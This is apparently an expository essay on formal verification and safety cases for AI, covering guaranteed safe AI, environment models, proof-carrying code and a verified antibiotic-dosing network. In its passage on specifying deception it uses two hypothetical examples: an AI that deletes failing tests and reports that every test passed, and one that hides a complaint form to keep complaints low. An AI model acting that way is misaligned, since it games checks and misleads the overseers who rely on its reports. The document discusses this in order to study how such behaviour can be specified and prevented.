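*Guaranteed safe AI* is the most ambitious attempt to include an AI's environment in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for systems with three components. The environment model, or world model, describes the effects the AI's outputs would have. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls his own version Safeguarded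 AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 5 in one column doesn't correspond to level 5 in another.

| Level | Environment model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements of a pool of people | Improvised tests |
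| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Random tests from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | Automated search for failures, using outputs |
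| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | The same search, using internal states as well |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run leaves uncovered |
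| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the short program that checks the proof, as with Lean's kernel, and not the AI itself.

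People do have to understand the other two components. Dalrymple and colleagues want an environment model that people can interpret, because people must be able to trust it, and a specification that regulators and the public can debate. In effect, people would need to understand a claim about the AI's surroundings instead of the AI's mechanism. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may often be easier, as in chess, where the rules are simpler than any program that plays well.

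Some of the examples are much closer to a mathematical specification than others. For an AI that translates code from one programming language to another, the specification is that the new program behaves like the old one, so the old program largely defines it. A faithful translation would also preserve bugs, such as the overflow in Bentley's binary search. For a medical AI, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, which nobody has yet expressed mathematically.

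### From a pump's commands to a patient's health

A property is usually harder to state the more it depends on the world outside the design. Suppose an AI controls a drug infusion pump. It is easy to state that the controller never commands more than 4 millilitres an hour, and proving this requires only the code and a model of the computer. But doctors care about the amount of drug. If the bag contains 1 milligram per millilitre, the limit is 4 milligrams an hour. If a nurse hangs a bag that is five times as strong, the patient can get 20 milligrams an hour. A guarantee about milligrams therefore requires an environment model that includes the bag and what the nurse might do with it.

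The drug's concentration in the blood also depends on the patient. During a steady infusion, it levels off when the body removes the drug as fast as the pump supplies it. At 4 milligrams an hour, a patient whose body clears the drug from 2 litres of blood an hour ends up with 2 milligrams per litre. A patient with damaged kidneys who clears only half a litre an hour ends up with 8. Whether 8 milligrams per litre harms her depends on her other illnesses and on what would have happened without the drug. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, but applying one here would require a model of her whole medical future.

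The useful properties that people can state exactly tend to concern what the computer itself does, such as a program never touching memory outside its own region or never revealing a secret key. Even proofs of these properties depend on a model of the hardware. A proof of memory safety normally assumes that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in some chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row, an effect called Rowhammer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

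Keys can leak in a similar way. Suppose a lock compares a 16-byte code with the secret one, byte by byte, and stops at the first mismatch. Somebody proves that its answers reveal only whether the whole code is right, but the proof uses a model that leaves out time. Each correct byte before the first mismatch makes the answer take slightly longer. An attacker who times the answers can therefore find the bytes one at a time, with at most 256 tries for each. The whole code takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Once designers add time to the model, they can require every comparison to take equally long and prove that the lock meets this requirement.

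A specification that omits deception is harder to repair, because there is no agreed property to add. Suppose an AI deletes the ten tests that its program fails and reports that every test in the file passed. The report is true, so a rule against false statements permits it. A rule against causing false beliefs would require a model of the reader, and it would also forbid an honest explanation that somebody misunderstands. A rule against saying what the AI believes to be false would require a way to read beliefs from a network, which Dalrymple and colleagues concede is difficult. A proof could not establish that people had read those beliefs correctly, just as it could not establish that they had labelled an autoencoder's features correctly.

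People can replace a vague property with something they can measure, but this is risky with a capable system. If a hospital tells an AI to keep the number of complaints low, it may make the complaint form hard to find. Another option is to specify the whole system but not its parts. Nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a pedestrian, but it is fairly easy to state that a car must not hit one. Part of the difficulty then moves to the environment model, which has to describe when the camera misses people.

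### Whether proofs can cover the physical world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI point out that no car or drone on sale comes with a proof that it will not hurt anyone. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered faults in the code, not the landing itself. Drones with a proof of safety would be very valuable, so if such proofs were practical, somebody would probably be selling them.

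Supporters reply that engineers design things so that simple models describe them well, as chip makers do with their design rules. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for designing things that people can analyse, but the engineers achieved a low failure rate rather than a proof. AI has made proofs much easier to produce since 2024, but a better theorem prover doesn't supply an accurate model of the street, which is the main thing missing when verifying a car.

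The critics also argue that biology and society have no complete set of rules from which to prove anything. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had proposed DNA synthesis machines with proofs of safety. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the testing library Hypothesis, objects that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Simulations are far too limited to provide such a proof. In 2022, researchers simulated a stripped-down bacterial cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus can take weeks to do its damage.

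The reply is that the machine doesn't need a model of biology. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. This is practical and would stop an AI from ordering an unlisted virus. But the proof would show only that the sequences made are on the list. People would still have to judge, without a proof, whether everything on the list is harmless, including what someone could make by joining permitted pieces. The harder version that critics raise is also an example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where an AI verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a bound, using a model of how molecular structures relate to disease.

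Supporters also argue that proof is increasingly needed because capable AI systems will find and exploit weaknesses that tests missed. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it makes the environment model harder to write, because the model has to cover whatever an intelligent attacker might try, including physical tampering.

The same problem arises when software interacts with other people's machines. Suppose an AI agent sends requests to websites, and its owner wants a guarantee that no request will trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. She can't state this property without a model of the server's code, which she has never seen and which may change tomorrow. But she can prove that every request follows the published format. If the server's operator proves that the server handles every such request safely, the two proofs together give her the guarantee. This is possible in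 principle, but it depends on other people verifying their software too, and most haven't.

### Models that are true, readable and useful

An environment model that could predict what people do might be as hard to understand as the AI it was meant to check. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. But a model can be true without predicting behaviour, they argue. The rules of chess specify only the moves an opponent may make, so a proof that a program never loses under those rules covers every opponent. An environment model can likewise list everything people might do, and the proof must then hold for each possibility.

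Such a model can be short and true, but it may rule out almost every useful action. Suppose it allows pedestrians to run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and a car drives past a crowded pavement two metres from its path. Anyone there could be in front of the car in two thirds of a second. To be sure of stopping by then, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can go no faster than 4 metres per second, or about 14 kilometres an hour, even with instant reactions. If the designers add the assumption that people don't run into the road, the proof allows 50 kilometres an hour, but it no longer covers a child who chases a ball into the road.

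A more detailed model could do better, for instance by distinguishing a child with a ball from an adult waiting for a bus. But each detail is another claim that may be false and that somebody has to check. If an AI wrote thousands of them, people would face a worse version of the problem of the million-line program. A checker can compare a program with its specification, but most environment models have no formal specification to be compared with, so people have to test their predictions against observations. If the same AI also wrote the design, its model may omit a hazard that the design creates.

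Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a design proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a controller acts ten times a second and ε is one in a million. The formula guarantees 96.5% for an hour, which is 36,000 steps, but only 42% for a day. A prover cannot determine ε. Being 95% confident that it is below one in a million requires about three million independent observations in which the model was right, and future conditions must resemble those observed. Over long periods, this measurement can limit the guarantee more than the proof does.

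They also argue that an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably only if sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. That may be true, but a verifier needs a better model than the AI does. An AI with a harmful plan can correct its course along the way and needs a model good enough only for that plan, while the verifier's model has to be good enough for everything the AI might do.

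### Proof or threat modelling

Hatfield-Dodds concludes that guaranteed safe AI shifts the problem to the environment model without solving it, because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He still thinks formal verification belongs in a portfolio of methods.

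Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model makes those beliefs explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. A list of threats in plain English also does this, and more people can read it. But a proof over a formal model also covers combinations of faults. Twenty possible faults can occur in more than a million combinations, too many for a team to discuss one at a time. A proof over a model that includes all twenty covers every combination, but it doesn't protect against a fault missing from the model.

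Threat modelling has to come first, because it identifies the faults a proof must address. The dispute is over how much effort to spend on proof afterwards. A proof seems well worth having for the drug pump, which has few parts and does one job. But most of the danger from a chatbot with millions of users probably lies in things nobody has modelled, so Hatfield-Dodds's priorities look better there.

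Both approaches miss things, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching a system in use for signs that its environment model is wrong, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if any appear. At Thule, people did this job when they weighed the alarm against Khrushchev's visit to New York, which no model of radar echoes would have included. Smith suggested that the treaty negotiators of 1985 find ways to slow the weapons down.

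## Designs built to be proved and understood

The theorems that limit verification concern arbitrary programs and networks, so people can still insist on a design built with a proof in mind instead of accepting whatever an AI or a training run produces. How much this helps depends on which tasks allow such a design and on what people give up to get it.

### One idea for the design and the proof

Suppose a programmer sorts a list by keeping its first k items in order, starting with k = 1. To get from k to k + 1, the program takes the next item and moves it left past every larger one. The first k + 1 items are then in order, and the program has lost none of them. When k reaches the length of the list, the whole list is in order. This description of the program is also most of a proof that it works. Programmers call a statement that stays true at every step an *invariant*. The proof of the hospital's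 five-comparison routine had no such idea in it and consisted only of 24 cases.

Some alignment researchers expect safe AI to resemble the sorting program. They think the missing piece is an insight into what it means for an AI to be aligned with people's wishes, and that once somebody has it, experts could supply the proofs in a year or two. They value a proof mainly as evidence of understanding, because a team that can't prove a system safe probably doesn't understand it well enough to predict whether it is. They point out that in other engineering a designer can make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, while nobody knows which number in a language model to double to make it safer.

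Other researchers doubt that the insight exists, because deception, unlike sorting, probably has no exact definition. People can still recognise blatant deception, so they can test for it, and a tester has to judge only one conversation at a time. Car makers rely on crash tests in a similar way, but they use them to catch mistakes in a design they already understand.

The sceptics seem right about deception for now, since nobody has formally defined it. But passing tests for blatant deception is weak evidence about a system that has learned to avoid blatant cases. Both sides also face the problem that a very capable AI may be valuable because it does things nobody thought to specify. No one in 1994 could have written the requirements for a cloud computing business. People could at most list what such an AI must never do, and "never break the law" has no formal definition either.

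Proofs are weaker evidence of understanding now that AI systems can write them. A person who proves that her program sorts almost certainly understands why it does. When an AI writes the proof, a checker can accept it even if nobody understands why the program works. The proof is still good evidence for its claim, but before treating it as evidence of understanding, a reviewer should ask whether a person can state the invariant it relies on.

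### A cipher whose proof was also the attack

Cryptographers have designed systems to be proved secure since the 1970s, and their record shows how this can go wrong. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) draws on that record to explain what a proof could do for AI. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was then working on the mathematics of safe AI.

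In 1979 Michael Rabin published a cipher with a security proof. The key's owner publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes. To send the owner a message, which is also a number, somebody squares it and sends the remainder after dividing by n. Rabin proved that anyone who can efficiently reverse this step can also factor n efficiently. Nobody knows how to factor large numbers quickly, but this hasn't been proved to be hard, so even with a perfect proof, the cipher's security depends on the assumption that it is.

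Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker has a much easier task if he can trick the owner into decrypting a message of his choice. For example, let n be 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it, and sends the remainder after dividing by n, which is 23. The squares of four numbers below 77 leave that remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The owner can't tell which of them the attacker started from. If she answers 32, he subtracts 10 to get 22. The largest common factor of 22 and 77 is 11, so he has factored n. If she answers 45, he gets the other prime, 7. If she answers 10 or 67, he tries again.

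The attack uses the same argument as the proof. Rabin had shown that anyone who can decrypt can factor, and the owner's answers let the attacker decrypt. The property that made the cipher's security provable therefore also exposed it to an attack that the proof did not cover.

MIRI describes two more kinds of failure. Attackers have broken ciphers by measuring how much power a device uses, which security proofs usually ignore. In 2009 a team broke a signature scheme that Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues had published as provably secure in 2007, because their four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A proof checker could have caught that error, but not the omission of power use from a proof.

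MIRI treated proof as a complement to testing that adds confidence, never as a guarantee. It still expected that a very powerful AI without a proof "definitely won't work". The history of ciphers doesn't support that. AES, which protects much of the internet's traffic, has no proof of Rabin's kind and has survived more than two decades of attempts to break it. An AI is much harder to understand than AES, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that every unproved system fails.

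MIRI did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI. It raised the possibility that only the top layer of control would be built in a way that lets people prove things about it.

### Code that arrives with its proof

In his 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code* for computers that have to run programs from strangers. The computer's owner sets a safety policy. When a program arrives, a tool reads the code and works out a formula that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy. The supplier must send a proof of this formula along with the program, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof.

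Suppose the policy lets a program read only positions 0 to 99 of an array. The program adds up the items in positions 0 to n − 1, and stops at once if n is more than 100. The formula, which takes one line to prove, is that whenever n ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ i < n, position i lies between 0 and 99. If somebody changes the loop so that it also reads position n, the tool works out a new formula, which is false when n is 100. It can't be proved, so the checker rejects the program, and the owner doesn't need to know who changed it or why.

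Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend this to every powerful AI. People would write the specification with AI assistance, and AI would write the code and the proof, but not the checker. A checker can be very small. The one they cite for the MetaMath proof system has 300 lines of Python. Special hardware would run only programs that have a suitable proof. The first things to protect would be nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, followed by the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

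This was only a proposal, and most of the hardware it calls for doesn't exist. The AI part has moved faster. Language models from 2025 could write a program with an accepted proof for 82% of one set of tasks in Dafny, though for only 27% in Lean. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected progress from splitting proofs into parts. If each extra line doubles the number of candidates, a 40-line proof has about a trillion candidates, while two 20-line proofs have about two million in total. But somebody first needs the insight to find the intermediate statement that joins the halves.

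Better provers don't fix a weak specification, as the empty-list routine showed. A thief with a stolen password could still get into a computer that provably admits nobody without valid credentials, a requirement Tegmark and Omohundro think is quite easy to specify. They also mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that no missile could launch without the correct code would still have been valid during that time.

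Their argument that proof is the only safe path starts from the fact that a computer has finitely many states. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, something can violate it, and a powerful AI may find out what. This is right for a fully specified machine, since one could in principle check every state. But a computer with a gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 states, so a proof may exist and be far too long to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't mean that there is a flaw. And as with Rabin's cipher, whatever violates the property may lie outside the model.

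### Turning a trained network into code

For many tasks, such as translation, nobody knows how to write good code directly. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest training a network first, using AI to work out what it has learned, and rewriting that as ordinary code. People would then verify the code and discard the network. They think this is possible because the advantage of networks is in learning algorithms rather than running them. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, so training can improve a network gradually, but code can't be adjusted in such small steps. Once the network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently.

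This approach makes it less important for an explanation to be faithful. Suppose somebody studies Bollig's second network, the one with weights like 0.33 and 1.03, and writes the program max(x₁, x₂). For the inputs −3 and −2, the program gives −2 and the network gives 0.07. The program explains the network incorrectly for these inputs, but replacing the network with it would be an improvement, and proving things about the program is easy.

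Extracting code from trained networks has so far worked on small problems. In 2024 a team led by Eric Michaud, which included Tegmark, built MIPS, a program that automatically turns small recurrent networks into Python code. It succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. These tasks had short solutions that a programmer could have written without training a network. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested tests of this kind, such as training a network on sorted lists and recovering the sorting algorithm it learned.

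They don't expect verified code to perform worse than the network it replaces. That is plausible where the network has learned an algorithm, but much of a language model's ability consists of facts and associations between words, which no short program contains. Code that kept them all would include enormous tables of numbers, about as hard to read as the original weights. Leaving them out would make the code readable but much less useful.

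One might also ask a model to write down its own knowledge as code, as scientists do when they turn a skill into a theory. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AI as capable as people could do this well, and that by then it may be too late. The other strategy they describe is to have a second AI examine the model's weights.

### Networks with few connections

People can also keep the network and change how they train it. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. They then removed every part that wasn't needed for a simple task, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a piece of text. This often left a small circuit whose units matched human concepts and whose connections the researchers could follow.

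At a given size, a network with more of its weights set to zero was easier to read but predicted code less well. Larger networks improved this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has more weights than that.

Fewer connections might make proofs easier too. If a unit adds up 1,000 inputs, each known to within 0.01, a verifier can bound the sum only to within 10. With four inputs, it can bound the sum to within 0.04. But a sparse network may need larger weights or more layers to do the same job, which would cancel some of the gain. A readable circuit for closing quotation marks also falls far short of a specification of dangerous behavior.

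### A proof that covers every future dose

The most complete example of a design built for proof combines an ordinary, unreadable network with a carefully chosen claim to prove about it. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) built a controller for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its level in the blood is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units, and about 9,000 parameters. The training data came from 50 simulated patients over 24 days.

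The safety claim is that the drug level never exceeds a limit, however long the treatment lasts. A network verifier can't prove this alone, because it considers one decision at a time and knows nothing about the body. Other tools follow the network and the patient together, step by step, but their errors build up, so they can cover only a limited number of steps. Sirman and colleagues looked for an invariant instead, and found one that fits on a line:

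drug level when the dose is chosen + the most this dose can ever add ≤ limit.

In their model, a dose D adds this much to the level after t hours:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it removes the drug, and V the volume the drug spreads through. After a single dose, the drug level rises to a peak and then falls. If kₐ is 1 and kₑ is 0.1 per hour, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours and equals 77% of D/V. When the next dose is due, at 12 hours, all the earlier doses are past their peaks, so their remaining contribution can only decline. If each dose satisfies the invariant, the level therefore stays within the limit until the next dose. By induction, this holds for any number of doses.

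The invariant also suits the verifier because it is a linear condition on the network's output. For a given patient the 77% is a constant, so the most a dose can add is a fixed number times the dose. If the limit is 20 milligrams per litre and the current level is 8, the dose may add at most 12, so D/V may be at most 15.5.

Marabou, a neural network verifier, checks this condition for every drug level up to the limit, ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kilograms, and stated ranges of temperature and white blood cell count. Rocq checks the proof that the condition keeps the drug level safe forever. Both tools get the condition from a single text in a specification language called Vehicle. The Rocq proof covers all patients, but Marabou has to check the network again for each patient's constants. Samuel Teuber and colleagues had earlier divided the work similarly for a network that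 avoids aircraft collisions.

This requires someone to understand the invariant, but not the network. Anyone who understands the invariant knows which number to change to add a safety margin. Suppose the patient's kidneys remove the drug four times more slowly than the proof assumes. The largest dose allowed when the drug level is zero then raises the level to a peak of 23.5 instead of 20. If the designers prove a limit of 17, the peak stays at 20 even with the slow kidneys, provided the controller gets a fresh measurement of the drug level before each dose.

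### What remains unproved about the controller

The whole guarantee depends on several links, and only one of them has a proof that Rocq has checked from start to finish.

| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The network satisfies the condition | Marabou's answer, with no certificate to check |
| Rocq and Marabou use the same condition | Vehicle's translation, also with no certificate |
| The rounded values of the two exponentials are safe | A calculation outside Vehicle, which Vehicle leaves to Rocq to verify |
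| The condition keeps the modelled level within the limit | A proof in Rocq |
| The model describes the patient | Medical knowledge, much simplified |

Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the solver or in the translation could invalidate the proof. They hope Vehicle will eventually produce certificates.

Sirman and colleagues also had to change the condition because Marabou can't handle strict inequalities. Marabou proves a claim by searching for a counterexample, so to prove that the level is at most the limit, it would have to search for a level strictly above it. The researchers instead required the level to stay strictly below the limit, but a patient who is already at the limit can't meet that. So they kept the strict condition only for levels up to 99% of the limit. Above that, the network must output less than a tiny amount ε,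 which counts as no dose. They proved in Rocq that the two parts together are enough. The machine that gives the drug has to treat such outputs as zero, or the proof doesn't apply to it.

Sirman and colleagues don't mention a further gap. Their formula for the total level adds up the controller's own doses but leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. They use the starting level only to choose the first dose. Suppose a patient starts at 18, with the same constants and a limit of 20. The first dose adds at most 2, and about 0.9 of it remains 12 hours later. The formula counts only that 0.9, so the second dose may add 19.1. But 5.4 of the original 18 is still in the blood, so the actual level can reach about 24. A controller that measures the blood would detect the extra drug and give less. The published theorem doesn't cover this case, but it probably could if somebody added the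 declining starting level to the sum, since the same induction seems to work.

The paper's explanation differs from the code in one place, as with the Navier–Stokes proof. The paper says that kₐ/(kₐ − kₑ) is negative when kₐ is the larger rate, but it is positive. The Vehicle code has the two cases correct. If the body removes the drug in proportion to its level, as the model assumes, then adding up the doses also gives the exact total, not an overestimate as the paper says, so there is no margin.

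The model of the patient is the weakest part of the work. Sirman and colleagues treat the body as a single container because this is easier to verify, although more accurate models exist. They argue that the method works for any swallowed drug, since only the constants change. Vancomycin is an awkward example, because the gut absorbs very little of it and doctors give it intravenously for severe infections. A drip would require a new calculation of the peak. The network's guarantee also covers temperatures only up to 40 °C. The simulation kept its patients within fixed limits, but a real fever can go higher.

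Even if every link holds, the theorem sets only an upper limit. Like the empty list, a network that always output half of ε would satisfy all the conditions without being useful, since the patient would never get any antibiotic. Sirman and colleagues have not evaluated how well their network treats infections, because they trained it only to demonstrate the method.

A lower limit looks feasible with the same approach. With the constants used here, the level just before the next dose is at least 0.30 times the current level plus 0.33 times D/V, which is again linear in the dose. A network could keep this lower bound above 5 milligrams per litre without exceeding the limit of 20. Doctors would still have to decide whether 5 is enough to cure patients.

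## Combining proof, understanding and tests in one safety argument

A hospital deciding whether to use the vancomycin controller has to weigh a checked proof, a solver's unchecked answer and a much simplified model of the patient. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers prepare for such decisions by writing a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives almost the same definition but adds that the argument must be defensible, which in practice means that somebody should challenge it before anyone relies on it.

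### A safety case for a drug pump

The hospital wants to claim that no patient on the infusion pump gets more than 4 milligrams of the drug an hour. This claim depends on three smaller ones. A formal proof shows that the controller never commands more than 4 millilitres an hour. Measurements on a test bench support the claim that the pump never delivers more than the controller commands, and the pharmacy's records support the claim that the bag never contains more than 1 milligram of the drug per millilitre.

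Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a strict method for writing such arguments. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), recommends deductive reasoning wherever possible, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This exposes missing assumptions. If the hospital leaves out the claim about the bag, 4 millilitres no longer implies 4 milligrams, and a reviewer can see the gap without knowing anything about pumps. A *side claim* justifies a step in the argument, for instance that the patient gets the drug only through this pump.

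The method's term for a recorded doubt is *defeater*. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that a defeater can challenge a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. One defeater for the third claim is that a nurse may hang a stronger bag. The hospital can answer it with a scanner that stops the pump if the label is wrong, but somebody may then object that nurses switch the scanner off in emergencies. The manifesto says people should actively search for defeaters, to counter their tendency to look for evidence that they are right. It also calls for a plain-language explanation of why the system has the properties claimed for it, which a proof checker doesn't supply.

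Some doubts can't be resolved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in its example is that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. The evidence supports the claim that monitoring detects the attacks, but there is doubt about how quickly. If nobody can resolve that doubt, the developer may accept it as a residual risk and weigh only the remaining evidence. But that evidence doesn't support "within a day", so it would be more honest to weaken the claim.

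Weighing the evidence is also difficult. One measure, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is log [P(C | E) / P(C)], where C is the claim and E the evidence. Evidence that raises a claim's probability from 50% to 90% scores 0.85 bits. Evidence that raises it from 98% to 99.9% scores only 0.03 bits, although it makes the claim twenty times less likely to be false. For a dangerous system, the second improvement may be the one that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby don't specify how much weight is enough, presumably because it depends on the use, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests.

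### Requirements, coverage and proof in aircraft software

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a standard published by the American body RTCA in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. The standard sets stricter objectives the worse a failure would be, with 71 objectives for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Engineers write down the requirements, trace the code back to them, and derive tests from the requirements rather than from the code. They then measure *structural coverage* by recording which parts of the code the tests ran.

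This would probably catch the line in the hospital's sorting routine that puts patient 4,711 first. The coverage record would show that no test had run the line, and the engineers would have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the line shouldn't be there.

The strictest level also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose train doors may open if the train has stopped and there is either a platform or an emergency. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough. The doors open when the train has stopped at a platform and there is no emergency. They stay shut if the only change is that the train is moving, or that there is no platform. If the train has stopped where there is no platform, adding an emergency opens them.

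Code coverage is nearly useless for testing a neural network, because the program that runs the network consists mostly of repeated multiplications and additions, and a single picture can cause every line to run. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement.

A supplement called DO-333 lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. Airbus had already done this for parts of the A380's software under the previous standard. The supplement requires engineers to show that the proof method is sound and to justify every assumption. If Bentley's binary search had been aircraft software, engineers would have had to justify the assumption that the machine's integers are unlimited, which they could not have done. Engineers who use proofs instead of test coverage also have to show by other means that the requirements are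 complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. They must still run some tests on the real hardware.

DO-178C lists many activities but explains little about why doing them makes a system safe. In the 2010s, a group convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration condensed the purpose of such rules into three *Overarching Properties*, which Michael Holloway of NASA has explained in several papers. *Intent* means that the written behaviour is what people want. *Correctness* means that the design does what is written, under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the design that the written behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

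The routine that returned an empty list was correct but failed on intent. A routine can also fail on innocuity. Suppose the hospital's routine sorts the records perfectly but also copies them to a file that anyone can read. A proof about the order of the records is still valid, and users will be happy with it, so only someone who looks for extra behaviour will find the leak.

Innocuity is probably the hardest of the three to establish for a large language model. A company may deploy one to translate letters, but the model can also write malicious code and persuade people of things. Translation requires almost none of what the model can do.

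### How much risk remains after a proof

Suppose the hospital has a proof that the pump cannot give an unsafe dose as long as four assumptions hold. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Where a real figure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The specification sets a safe limit for these patients | 1% | Independent doctors, and faults found in similar specifications |
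| The environment model describes the bags, pump and nurses correctly | 5% | Observations on the wards |
| The file in the pump is the one that was proved | 0.1% | Checksums and records of past mix-ups |
| The proof checker is correct | 0.01% | Its history of bugs, and agreement with other checkers |

An unsafe dose is possible only if at least one assumption is false. The chance of that is at most 6.11%, the sum of the four figures, even if the assumptions tend to fail together. If they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.9999, or about 6.05%. The chance of harm may be lower, since a bag that is slightly too strong does little damage when the pump is running slowly.

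A perfect checker would lower the limit only from 6.11% to 6.10%, while reducing the doubt about the environment from 5% to 1% would lower it to 2.11%. The proof removes the risk that the code breaks the specification, and most of the remaining risk lies in assumptions that people have to judge by understanding and testing. An engineer who understands the controller knows that it counts millilitres and never measures the drug, so she will worry that some bags may be wrong. If the hospital then checks about 300 bags at random and all are right, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong.

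The figures are easy to dispute. People can count how often a bag is wrong, but the dose limit is either safe for these patients or it isn't, so the 1% is somebody's degree of confidence, and another doctor might say 10%. Past faults give some guidance. Bursuc and colleagues judged roughly 9% of the specifications they inspected to be too weak, and if that rate applied here, the total would be 14.11%. But their specifications were for programming exercises, and a hospital would presumably review its own more carefully.

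An unlisted assumption is a more serious problem because the sum leaves out its risk. If someone can change the pump's settings over the hospital network and the proof ignores the network, the true risk may exceed 6.11%, and the calculation wouldn't show it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* reports Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. DO-178C doesn't turn its objectives into a failure rate for software either.

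The calculation is still useful for deciding what to work on next. Even if every percentage could be wrong by a factor of three, the doubt about the environment would be at least 1.7% and the doubt about the checker at most 0.03%, so improving the checker can wait. The calculation doesn't show whether to work on the environment or the specification first, because with the same margin of error the doubt about the specification could be as high as 3%.

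### Proved or not, understood or not

The claims a safety case can support depend on whether the design has a proof and whether anyone understands its mechanism. Suppose the pump's controller has a proof and is short enough for engineers to understand. The hospital can claim that the dose stays within the limit as long as the assumptions hold, and its engineers can predict what happens when an assumption fails. The hospital cannot claim that the treatment works, because the proof establishes only an upper limit on the dose. The most useful monitoring would check the assumptions, for example by scanning each bag and measuring the drug in the patient's blood.

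If a million-line program has been proved never to write outside its own memory, but nobody understands how it works, its owner can claim only that property. The owner can't claim that the program is harmless in other ways or that the next version will have the same property. Tests should concentrate on behaviour the specification doesn't cover. Blocking anything the program doesn't need to do, such as opening network connections, would also help.

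Programmers understood Java's old binary search, but it had not been proved correct for the integers that Java uses. They could fairly claim to know how it worked and what most changes would do, but not that it worked for every array. The most valuable tests would have covered the extremes, an empty array and the largest one the language allowed.

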